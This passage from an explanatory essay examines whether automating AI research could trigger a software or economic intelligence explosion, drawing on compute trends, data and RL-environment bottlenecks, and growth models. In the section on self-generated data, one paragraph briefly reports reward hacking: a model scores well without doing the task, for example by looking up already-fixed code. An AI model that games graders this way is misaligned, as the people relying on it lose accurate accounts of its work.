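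A fixed stock of chips can also be large. A company whose compute stopped growing today could still train at today's frontier scale, where a new method as scale-dependent as the Transformer might bring a very large gain at once. The company would lose only the extra gains that its existing methods would have brought in larger runs. Forethought therefore thinks that scale-dependence can support an argument for a software explosion as well as one against it. If different algorithms are useful at each scale, past progress is a poor guide to how many useful algorithms remain to be found at the current scale.

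### What researchers look for

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to get larger. Economists call this directed technical change. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have no reason to look for methods that work well only with more compute, and could not test them properly if it found them. It would instead look for ways to get more from the runs its budget allowed, as many university groups do now.

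Progress on small models gives this argument some support. The compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy has fallen 700-fold since 2019, after the switch to Transformers and at a fixed, modest level of capability. The 2026 essay discusses a similar case, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. The essay gives a rough guess that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, which leaves a 100-fold gain from software in seven years, or almost two-fold a year. The largest part of that software gain is 8-fold from better data, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data.

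The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a larger example. Export controls limited its access to advanced chips. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on faster chips. But he adds that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient but didn't lead it to a separate set of small-scale algorithms.

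Methods that work well at large scale can come from small experiments. According to a reply to Josephson's essay, researchers first found both the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs using roughly 10^19 calculations, about one ten-millionth of what a frontier training run uses. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find the next such method the same way.

Ho thinks methods that overcome the training bottleneck are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year of automating AI research at about 15 per cent, near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent.

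### If compute grows more slowly

Compute is more likely to grow slowly than to stop growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete. With Y for the time horizon, their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × T)

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

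The first equation makes the usual assumption that the effects of algorithms and training compute multiply, so the forecast does not include scale-dependence. The second is Jones's equation with experimental compute (E) as the only research input. It contains no human or AI researchers, so the model rules out a software explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

In the long run, A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

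growth rate of Y = ε(Y,T) × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Slower compute growth holds back AI progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

This result holds only if ε(Y,T) stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude, each 1 per cent increase in compute came with a time horizon roughly 0.45 per cent longer, so ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

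The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In this scenario, compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

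A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone six years away takes nine years, and one twelve years away takes 21. The delays also grow if larger models gain less from extra compute. When Whitfill and colleagues include this effect, the delay in reaching 50 per cent reliability on week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

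Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

AI researchers could have a larger effect, because better algorithms let each chip run more of them. Suppose AI labour can replace some experiments (σ = 1), experimental compute has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, and λ and β are both 1. If all kinds of compute grow at the same rate, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as compute grows, instead of at the same rate. But AI researchers also run on chips, so halving compute growth still halves progress in the long run. The only exception is if the feedback from better algorithms to more AI researchers is strong enough for progress to accelerate even when compute stops growing. In that case, the forecast delays would no longer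 apply.

### How fast training compute is growing

The scenario's slowdown begins around 2028, so figures from 2026 can't yet test it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

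Training compute per model has grown five-fold a year on average since 2020. Growth may have changed recently without showing in that average, and developers have published little about training compute since 2024. Part of the growth came from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense. Growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips to each run faster than before.

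Recent gains in capability are hard to explain by compute alone. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Training compute shows no matching jump. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho attributes this kind of progress to developers training their models on better data.

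## Data: what is scarce, and whether use and income supply more

Developers train models on four main kinds of data.

| Kind of data | What developers do with it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Pre-train a model to predict it | Websites, books, articles, public code |
| Expert-written examples | Show the model good answers and the reasoning behind them | Paid doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists |
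| Training environments | Let the model attempt tasks and score the results automatically | Specialist suppliers and developers' own staff |
| Records of real use | Teach the model how people do a job, or how well its own work turned out | Customers, employees, machines such as self-driving cars |

A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a website. Each task in it consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the attempt. For example, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a copy of Airbnb, and the grader checks its answer. Developers use these scores for reinforcement learning.

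Good environments are currently the scarcest of the four. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI laboratories for a newsletter article in January 2026, and call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare the shortage to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough compute. They describe the environments of 2025 as rudimentary, with office tools that lacked basic features such as search. They founded Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

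Models have kept improving even though forecasts from 2022 had high-quality human text running out by 2026. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and put more of their effort into post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning. That compute is useful only if there are enough good tasks to train on.

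### Why a fixed stock of text limits a model

*Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to many training runs:

prediction error = floor + a ÷ N^p + b ÷ D^q

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and a, b, p and q are constants. The floor is the error that even a perfect model would make. A larger model shrinks only the middle term, so if the last two terms are equal today, an infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only half of the avoidable error.

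Better methods can relax this limit by getting more out of the same text. The study represents them by replacing D with "effective data":

effective data = D × e^(g × years)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. If g is 0.7, efficiency doubles every year, so after three years a model learns as much from a trillion words as it would have learned from eight trillion before. Under this assumption, a feedback loop with no new outside data can continue as long as AI keeps finding more efficient methods.

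Ho and his co-authors attributed most past progress to more efficient use of data rather than of model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls it "pretty weak evidence". The margins of error were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated progress to model size.

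D counts words regardless of their quality. If a developer replaces junk web pages with the same number of words from textbooks, the error falls and the formula shows a gain in data efficiency, even though the algorithm is the same. Better data, rather than better algorithms, could therefore explain most of the measured gain.

### Better algorithms or better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says their designs and training methods are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code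 and multiple-choice questions, like a pupil drilled from childhood for one exam.

Beren relies on experience in the field and says he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes a test: train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on each year's data, with the same compute each time. He would bet heavily that the newer data improves results more than the newer design does.

Ho now also thinks that most of the gain comes from data. His best guess is that software improves ten-fold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He doubts that differences between their algorithms can explain so much. Data can greatly reduce the compute needed, for instance through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent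 of the training compute.

That figure leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but it can't by itself improve on the best model. Ho is also doubtful because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

If Beren is right, past growth rates overstate the strength of the core feedback loop. Suppose measured efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1. If half of the doublings in efficiency came from data that people were paid to write, algorithms alone improved only 1.7-fold a year and the return is 0.5. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that shared the essay, predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then disappoint people.

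This calculation treats data as outside the loop. But if AI can filter text, write worked solutions and build environments, AI research also produces better data, and the return rises again. Cunningham and colleagues expect a one-time gain from filtering pre-training text, but say the supply of post-training data can keep growing, with AI helping to produce it. Ho thinks better environments alone might drive a software explosion. Gains from data may also depend less on larger training runs than gains from algorithms such as the Transformer do. How much useful data AI can make without people therefore matters more for the future than the dispute over past progress.

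### Data that AI makes for itself

AI can make its own data most easily when a computer can check the answer. The model attempts a problem many times, and a grader compares its answers with the known solution or runs its code against tests. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers can also save the successful attempts as worked examples for other models. People supply the problem and the check, but the model writes the solutions, which may be better than any a person has written. Without the check, training would also reinforce the model's mistakes.

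Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for each thing the model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in pre-training a model learns from every token (a word or part of a word), while in reinforcement learning it may have to write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a result. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model passes 2 per cent of the time. A laboratory that replaces human text with data generated by its models therefore needs more chips.

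The tasks also have to match the model's ability. Reinforcement learning compares good attempts with bad ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. As a model improves, some tasks that were too hard become useful while others become too easy, so it needs a continuing supply of harder tasks to keep learning.

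Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of tasks. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years without a break to solve them. To use as much compute for reinforcement learning as leading developers then used for pre-training, a laboratory would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work. Existing tests of AI agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, which is too few to train a model, though enough to evaluate one.

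Barnett and colleagues suggest getting the tasks from existing software. The model receives a detailed description of a program and must write a new version that behaves identically, which a grader can check by comparing the two. There is plenty of software to copy, but writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering. They also doubt that this would teach a model to manage a project or plan outside software.

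Mechanize tells job applicants that AI already automates parts of task creation and that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents. Full automation lowers quality, however. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), the company's founders argue that mass-produced tasks are less varied and teach the model less than carefully made ones.

Graders also have faults, and a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of changes.

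It is unclear how much improving the environments would help. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 forum essay, is sceptical of the argument that laboratories have so far increased compute while using poor environments, and that good ones would therefore bring a sudden jump. The argument is hard to refute because a disappointing result can always be blamed on the environments.

### Where feedback is slow

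Some work is hard for computers to check, even in software engineering. Erdil and colleagues give the examples of whether code will be easy to maintain and whether an agent has served a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want. Another AI model can grade such work against written criteria, but it may judge no better than the model it is grading.

Human judgement is slow, expensive and open to manipulation. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a 2026 conference talk, the venture investor Brian Zhan argues that people "form opinions, not measurements", and that more lasting feedback comes from the physical world. His examples include companies that test new materials in a laboratory or train robots on real tasks.

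Physical feedback takes time. If a program's tests run in ten seconds, a model can go through about three million rounds of trial and correction in a year, one after another. It can go through only 365 if each round needs a day-long laboratory experiment, and only one if each round needs a year of sales figures to judge a business plan. Running more experiments at once would not shorten a round. Simulations can be faster, but someone has to check them against reality first.

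AI may therefore improve much faster at checkable work than at everything else, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. A shortage of data on medicine or management would weaken the economic feedback loop, because AI would bring in less revenue from those fields. It wouldn't necessarily stop the core feedback loop, since much of the work of improving algorithms is checkable.

### What laboratories spend and what it buys

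Laboratories publish little about their spending on data, so most figures come from suppliers and the press. Scale AI and Surge AI, two large suppliers of expert data, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, and Beren believes most of that revenue came from large AI laboratories. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By mid-2026, according to Zhan, leading laboratories were "budgeting billions".

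Compute still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. They also collected prices for environments:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

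Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive use. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train a model on one task, so spending less on the task itself can cost more than it saves.

These prices give a rough cost for the 10,000 years of tasks that Barnett and colleagues say reinforcement learning needs. If each task takes a person eight hours, a laboratory would need about 11 million tasks, costing $2 billion to $22 billion in total. The largest developers could afford the lower end of that range. Longer tasks would reduce the number needed, but each would probably cost more.

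A laboratory that doubled its budget would not immediately get twice as many good tasks, however. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking the quality of their work is hard. Buyers have to make sure, for example, that the experts aren't handing in an AI's answers. Another supplier said that its revenue was limited only by how fast it could create tasks of the required quality. The same limit applies to expert-written examples.

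Money does even less to increase the supply of human text. A laboratory can pay for access to private archives or for better filtering, but it can't buy new writing on the scale of the internet. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the text used to train GPT-3 would take people tens of thousands of years to write. At $20 an hour, 20,000 years of non-stop writing would cost about $3.5 billion. Current models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, roughly 100 times as much text, which would cost about $350 billion.

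Collecting records of real use depends mainly on access to the software and its users. A company with a popular product can collect them as it grows. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. Other developers need cooperation from the software's owner or the workers' employer. OpenAI, for example, has partnered with Shopify and Stripe, while Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent.

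### When work produces the data

As AI does more work, it can also collect more records of that work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model this loop for a whole economy. Output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Whoever does the task, the work adds to the stock of data about it, D, and the data never go out of date. AI's productivity in the task is:

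AI productivity = f × D^η

The exponent η (eta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra data helps. The factor f is larger for tasks where data are easier to learn from. Most of the model's simulations use an η of 0.2, which means AI needs 32 times as much data to become twice as productive.

Work produces data that make AI more productive, and AI then becomes cheaper than people in more tasks. People who do the remaining tasks produce data that help AI replace them.

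Farboodi and colleagues first hold the number of machines fixed and assume that each task learns only from its own data. If σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually do almost everything. If σ is higher and the tasks differ enough in how well they use data, automation stops before that point. With an η of 0.2, the threshold for σ is 5, while economists usually assume a σ below 1 for the whole economy.

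A low σ helps automation here, although it makes bottlenecks worse in other models. When tasks can't replace one another, the economy has to keep producing all of them, which generates data even on those that had little. If tasks are easy to replace, firms use machines where AI is already good, so data on those tasks keeps growing and the rest fall further behind.

Even when automation is eventually complete, it can take a very long time. In the long run, the share of tasks that people do falls in proportion to:

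time^(−η ÷ (1 − η))

With an η of 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, so the human share of tasks halves each time the time since the start grows 16-fold. If people did 10 per cent of tasks after ten years, they would do 5 per cent after 160 years. The early phase can be much faster, with automation advancing at a roughly steady pace.

The slowdown comes from a weak feedback loop. When a fixed number of machines do nearly all the work, 1 per cent more data raises output, and therefore the yearly flow of new data, by only η per cent, well below the 1 per cent needed to keep growth steady. The tasks left to people do not cause the slowdown, because their share shrinks as fast as AI's productivity rises.

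Data from one task can also help with another, as when practice at coding improves a model's general reasoning. Farboodi and colleagues show that if a chain of such links connects every task to every other, automation is eventually complete whatever the value of σ. Better sharing of data gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run speed.

The links also affect the order in which automation spreads. In one example, a core of data-rich work such as software shares data internally but passes little on to the rest of the economy. Stronger sharing within the core can delay automation elsewhere, because the core attracts most of the machines. Under the model's formula, this happens only if σ is above one. If σ is below one, a more productive core needs fewer machines, which makes them cheaper for the rest of the economy.

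The model assumes that all work leaves usable records at no cost, that firms share them freely, and that AI's productivity has no upper limit. For many tasks, it would also be hard to get started, because AI that can't yet do a task won't be used for it and so can't learn from doing it. Farboodi and colleagues expect paid experts and recordings of people at work to provide the first data, after which using the AI can generate the rest.

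If output also pays for more machines, however, growth speeds up, and in the model output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens because, once machines do nearly all the work, 1 per cent more machines and 1 per cent more data together raise output by 1 + η per cent, which is more than 1 per cent. Farboodi and colleagues prove this for an economy in which all tasks are alike and don't share data.

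Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output, machines wear out at 5 per cent a year, and each unit of machinery produces 0.4 units of output a year. Investment alone then makes the economy grow by 5 per cent a year (0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05). Once data has increased 32-fold, each machine produces twice as much, and the same rate of investment raises growth to 15 per cent. Growth would have stayed at 5 per cent without the extra data and slowed towards zero without the extra machines.

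## How higher output pays for further AI progress

In that example, the economy pays for new machines out of its own output. This is the economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises output, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable again. Unlike the core feedback loop, it increases the supply of these inputs, and a shortage of them could hold back better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues interpret output, Y, as either that of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. The feedback loop is already running at the company level, because a developer whose better model attracts more customers can afford more chips and data. This loop can run quickly even if AI hardly affects the wider economy, since one company can buy many more chips without raising their price much. If every company did this at once, chip factories could not meet the demand.

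If a company's annual revenue started at $50 billion and tripled every year, it would match world output, about $100 trillion, in seven years. Long before then, the company's growth would depend on how much AI added to world output.

Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They assume that yearly additions to compute and data rise in proportion to output. Progress then accelerates by itself if three strengths add up to more than one. (β is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find.)

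| Route | Strength |
|---|---|
| More capable AI finds better algorithms | ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ β |
| Output pays for training compute and data | ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] |
| Output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers | ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ β |

With a core loop of 0.4 and a β of 0.8, the first strength is 0.5, so progress slows without outside help. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capability raises output by 0.3 per cent, that algorithms and training compute each raise capability one for one, and that 1 per cent more compute for both experiments and AI researchers speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.6 per cent. Even if extra data adds nothing, the second strength is then 0.3 and the third is 0.225. The three add up to 1.025, so progress accelerates even though the core loop has only half the strength needed to accelerate progress on its own.

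In the second route, higher output pays for larger training runs and more data. If the strength of this route exceeded one, AI progress would accelerate even without better algorithms.

These numbers are invented, and the economic loops require estimates of five more elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loops out of their calibration, for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower.

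### Why AI would restore an old loop

For most of history, higher output produced more workers. More food supported more people, who grew more food and found better ways to farm. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 60 years to double from 1.6 billion in 1900.

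Higher output stopped leading to population growth when people in richer countries began having fewer children. It still pays for more machines. A company can also hire researchers away from other work, but that doesn't increase the number of researchers in the world.

If AI can do a researcher's work, an investor can add to the research workforce by buying chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe this as making labour "accumulable", meaning that the economy can build up its stock of labour by reinvesting output. Their simplest model is:

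Y = A × M^m

Y is the economy's output and A is its productivity. M is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and m is the elasticity of output with respect to that stock.

Suppose output rises by 1 per cent, and the economy spends 1 per cent more on both machines and research. The extra machines raise output by m per cent. The extra research raises productivity by a percentage equal to the return to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32 for the American economy, using estimates from Bloom and colleagues. The next round of growth is therefore (m + 0.32) times as large as the first, so growth accelerates if m is above 0.68.

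When AI can do all work, doubling the number of machines and AI workers should double output, which makes m equal to one and the total 1.32. Land or another input that nobody can duplicate would lower m, but growth would still accelerate unless m fell below 0.68.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be very fast without any new technology. They leave research out and let the economy invest in ordinary machines and AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

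cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

By one estimate, chips able to do as many calculations as a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy would have to save only 20 per cent of its output, which Western countries have often done. If an AI worker cost $50,000, the economy would have to save 46 per cent. Delays of a few years between spending and getting the AI workers would reduce the growth rate only slightly.

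Nobody knows how closely software can match the brain's efficiency, so the $15,000 figure is a rough guide. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their main doubts concern regulation, how fast AI can take over tasks, and inputs that are hard to increase quickly, such as land and energy.

### How far the ordinary economy is from the threshold

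The American economy already reinvests its output in machines, and some of those machines help with research. The simplest case in the model of Davidson and colleagues shows why this doesn't lead to explosive growth. The number of people is fixed, and the economy has no AI workers:

Y = constant × A × M^0.4

growth rate of A = constant × M^0.1 × A^(−3.1)

Labour receives 60 per cent of income in production, so machines have an exponent of 0.4. In research, machines have a share of only 0.1. A β of 3.1 corresponds to a return to research of 0.32.

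If the stock of machines grows by 1 per cent, output rises by 0.4 per cent directly. Research effort also rises by 0.1 per cent, which in the long run raises productivity by about 0.03 per cent (0.1 ÷ 3.1). In total, output rises by 0.43 per cent. Output would have to rise by more than 1 per cent for the stock of machines to grow faster in the next round.

Productivity has to make up for the 0.6 that machines do not contribute, so the condition for explosive growth is:

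machines' share in research ÷ β > labour's share in production

Multiplying both sides by β gives the form that Davidson and colleagues use:

β × labour's share in production < machines' share in research

The left side is 1.86 (3.1 × 0.6) and the right side is 0.1. Even if ordinary machines did all the research, the right side would rise only to 1. Growth would still not explode unless machines also took over a good part of production.

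### Adding AI workers

AI workers differ from ordinary machines because research can make them much cheaper. In the full model, the amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of its software, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much the economy has spent on chips. AI can work in four sectors, each with its own automation share, f. Growth becomes explosive if:

1 × f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A + 1 × f_Y > 1

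The four terms show what happens when AI labour increases by 1 per cent.

| Sector | Automation share | Effect of 1 per cent more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f_S | Software becomes 1 × f_S per cent more efficient |
| Hardware research | f_H | A dollar buys 5 × f_H per cent more computing |
| Research for the rest of the economy | f_A | Higher productivity raises output by 0.53 × f_A per cent |
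| Production of goods and services | f_Y | Output rises by 1 × f_Y per cent |

The coefficients for software and hardware are the returns to research in those sectors.

The other two coefficients include the effect of buying more ordinary machines. A 1 per cent gain in productivity raises output by 1 per cent at first. The extra output then pays for more machines, which raise output further, until the total gain is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 per cent. The coefficient for general research is therefore 0.32 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.53. In production, more AI labour has an immediate effect of 0.6 × f_Y. Dividing this by 0.6 leaves f_Y, so the coefficient is one.

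Higher output also pays for more chips in the same proportion. All four effects therefore increase AI labour, and if they total more than 1 per cent, each round of growth is larger than the last.

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the coefficients add up to 7.53, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.53, or about 13 per cent. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 per cent. Also using AI in production and general research, where it raises output directly, lowers the threshold by only about 3.4 percentage points. This difference understates the importance of spending, because a better chip adds to AI labour only after someone buys it.

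Automation below the threshold can still raise growth a great deal. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. At 8 per cent the sum is 0.6, so each round of extra AI labour is 60 per cent as large as the one before, and the rounds total 2.5 times the first. At 12 per cent the sum is 0.9, and the total is about ten times the first round.

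Just above the threshold, an explosion may take many decades. In the simulations, output becomes infinite after 16 years if AI does 15 per cent of tasks, and after nine years if it does 20 per cent. Infinite output means only that growth has become too fast for the model to describe sensibly.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the tasks in the other three sectors. The four sectors' contributions add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 1.33, and simulated output becomes infinite within about six years. Software research contributes 1, which is exactly enough for steady growth, and hardware research contributes three-quarters of the excess.

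### What the thresholds assume

The software coefficient matters most in the six-year simulation because AI does all the work in the software sector. If the return to software research were 0.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.83, and growth would not explode.

The coefficient of 5 for hardware comes from Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every couple of years. Forethought starts from a similar figure but reduces it to about 3 because it assumes that human thinking makes up only 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research. The rest is equipment and other inputs that AI workers would not replace. With a coefficient of 3, the threshold for equal automation in all sectors rises from 13 to 18 per cent.

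The next table keeps software research fully automated and shows how much of the work in the other three sectors AI would then have to do.

| Return to software research | Threshold if the hardware return is 5 | Threshold if the hardware return is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 11% |
| 1 | Any automation is enough | Any automation is enough |

The lowest software return comes from Ho and Whitfill, who estimate it from OpenAI's growth and then divide by three to account for a fixed stock of chips. That adjustment is too large here, because in this model output pays for more chips. Even with this low return, an explosion would require AI to do only 10 to 15 per cent of the work elsewhere, so a software loop too weak to accelerate alone could still be part of one.

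Moore's law may also be a poor guide to chip research done by AI. Chips are getting closer to physical limits, and its record comes from decades when research effort grew gradually. If AI suddenly added many more researchers, there might be too many to work usefully at once.

The 13 per cent threshold looks surprisingly low partly because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at one, so scarce human labour never becomes a bottleneck.

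Suppose instead that σ is 0.5, AI does 20 per cent of tasks in every sector, and each AI task starts with as much labour as each human task. The sum starts at 1.5, well above the threshold of one. It falls to one once AI labour has grown by about 63 per cent relative to human labour, and to below 0.2 after a ten-fold rise. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation would offset them.

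The simulation assumes investment rates of 41 per cent of output and, for computing hardware, 25 per cent. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of output in the first quarter of 2026. The assumed rates affect how soon an explosion arrives but not the thresholds, which depend only on how strongly each round of growth feeds the next.

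A 25 per cent investment rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the six-year scenario. If AI does 5 per cent of production tasks and σ is one, it earns 5 per cent of labour's income, or about 3 per cent of output. Investors would spend about eight times that on hardware every year. They might do so if they expected AI's earnings to rise very quickly, or if a government paid.

In the calibration, extra output buys more AI workers but not larger training runs. AI workers become cheaper and more numerous, but spending doesn't make them more capable. This omission makes the model conservative, because larger training runs could improve AI's research ability and extend the range of tasks it can do.

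### Software, chip designs and chip factories

The formula adds up the strength of each loop but doesn't show how long each loop takes to complete a round. A software improvement can spread to existing chips almost at once, while a company that wants more chips than the world's factories can make has to wait for new factories.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides recursive AI improvement into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research at companies that design chips (such as Nvidia), make them (such as TSMC), and build the machines that print them (such as ASML). In the chip-production loop, robots do all the work, from mining and transporting materials to building and running the factories.

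| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 times |

All the chances assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. Forethought calls them very rough.

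The chip-production loop is the most likely to accelerate because physical production is easy to repeat. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, provided they have the materials. In Davidson and colleagues' formula, fully automated production contributes exactly one, the amount needed for steady growth. Any improvement in the robots then raises the total above one, so growth accelerates. Scarce materials could bring the total below one, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

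For chip technology, Forethought doubles its return from 3 to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. It then lowers this to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. A return of 4 is far above the threshold, so a chance of only 65 per cent implies serious doubt that the past record will hold. Forethought mentions experts who think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits.

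The returns of the separate loops add up, so a combination can accelerate even if none of its loops could alone. Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. If the loops' chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough alone would be about 83 per cent. Forethought's 75 per cent is lower, which makes sense because the same setback could weaken several loops. For example, both chip loops would weaken if extra compute stopped making AI more intelligent.

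Forethought expects the software loop, the weakest of the three, to start first, because software research takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own work as training data. Chip research is also mostly mental work, but specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another, and testing an idea may take a physical experiment. Chip production needs capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

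This order leads to three scenarios that Forethought considers plausible:

- The software and chip-technology loops are too weak. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates slowly as robots expand chip production.
- AI software improves quickly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down. A second acceleration comes later from chips and factories.
- Software improves by a factor of a million or more within months. AI then shortens the delays in chip design and factory building, so the later loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

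In the first two scenarios, AI well beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion. An economic loop can therefore relieve a shortage of chips, but AI progress can still be delayed for years.

### When investment depends on expected returns

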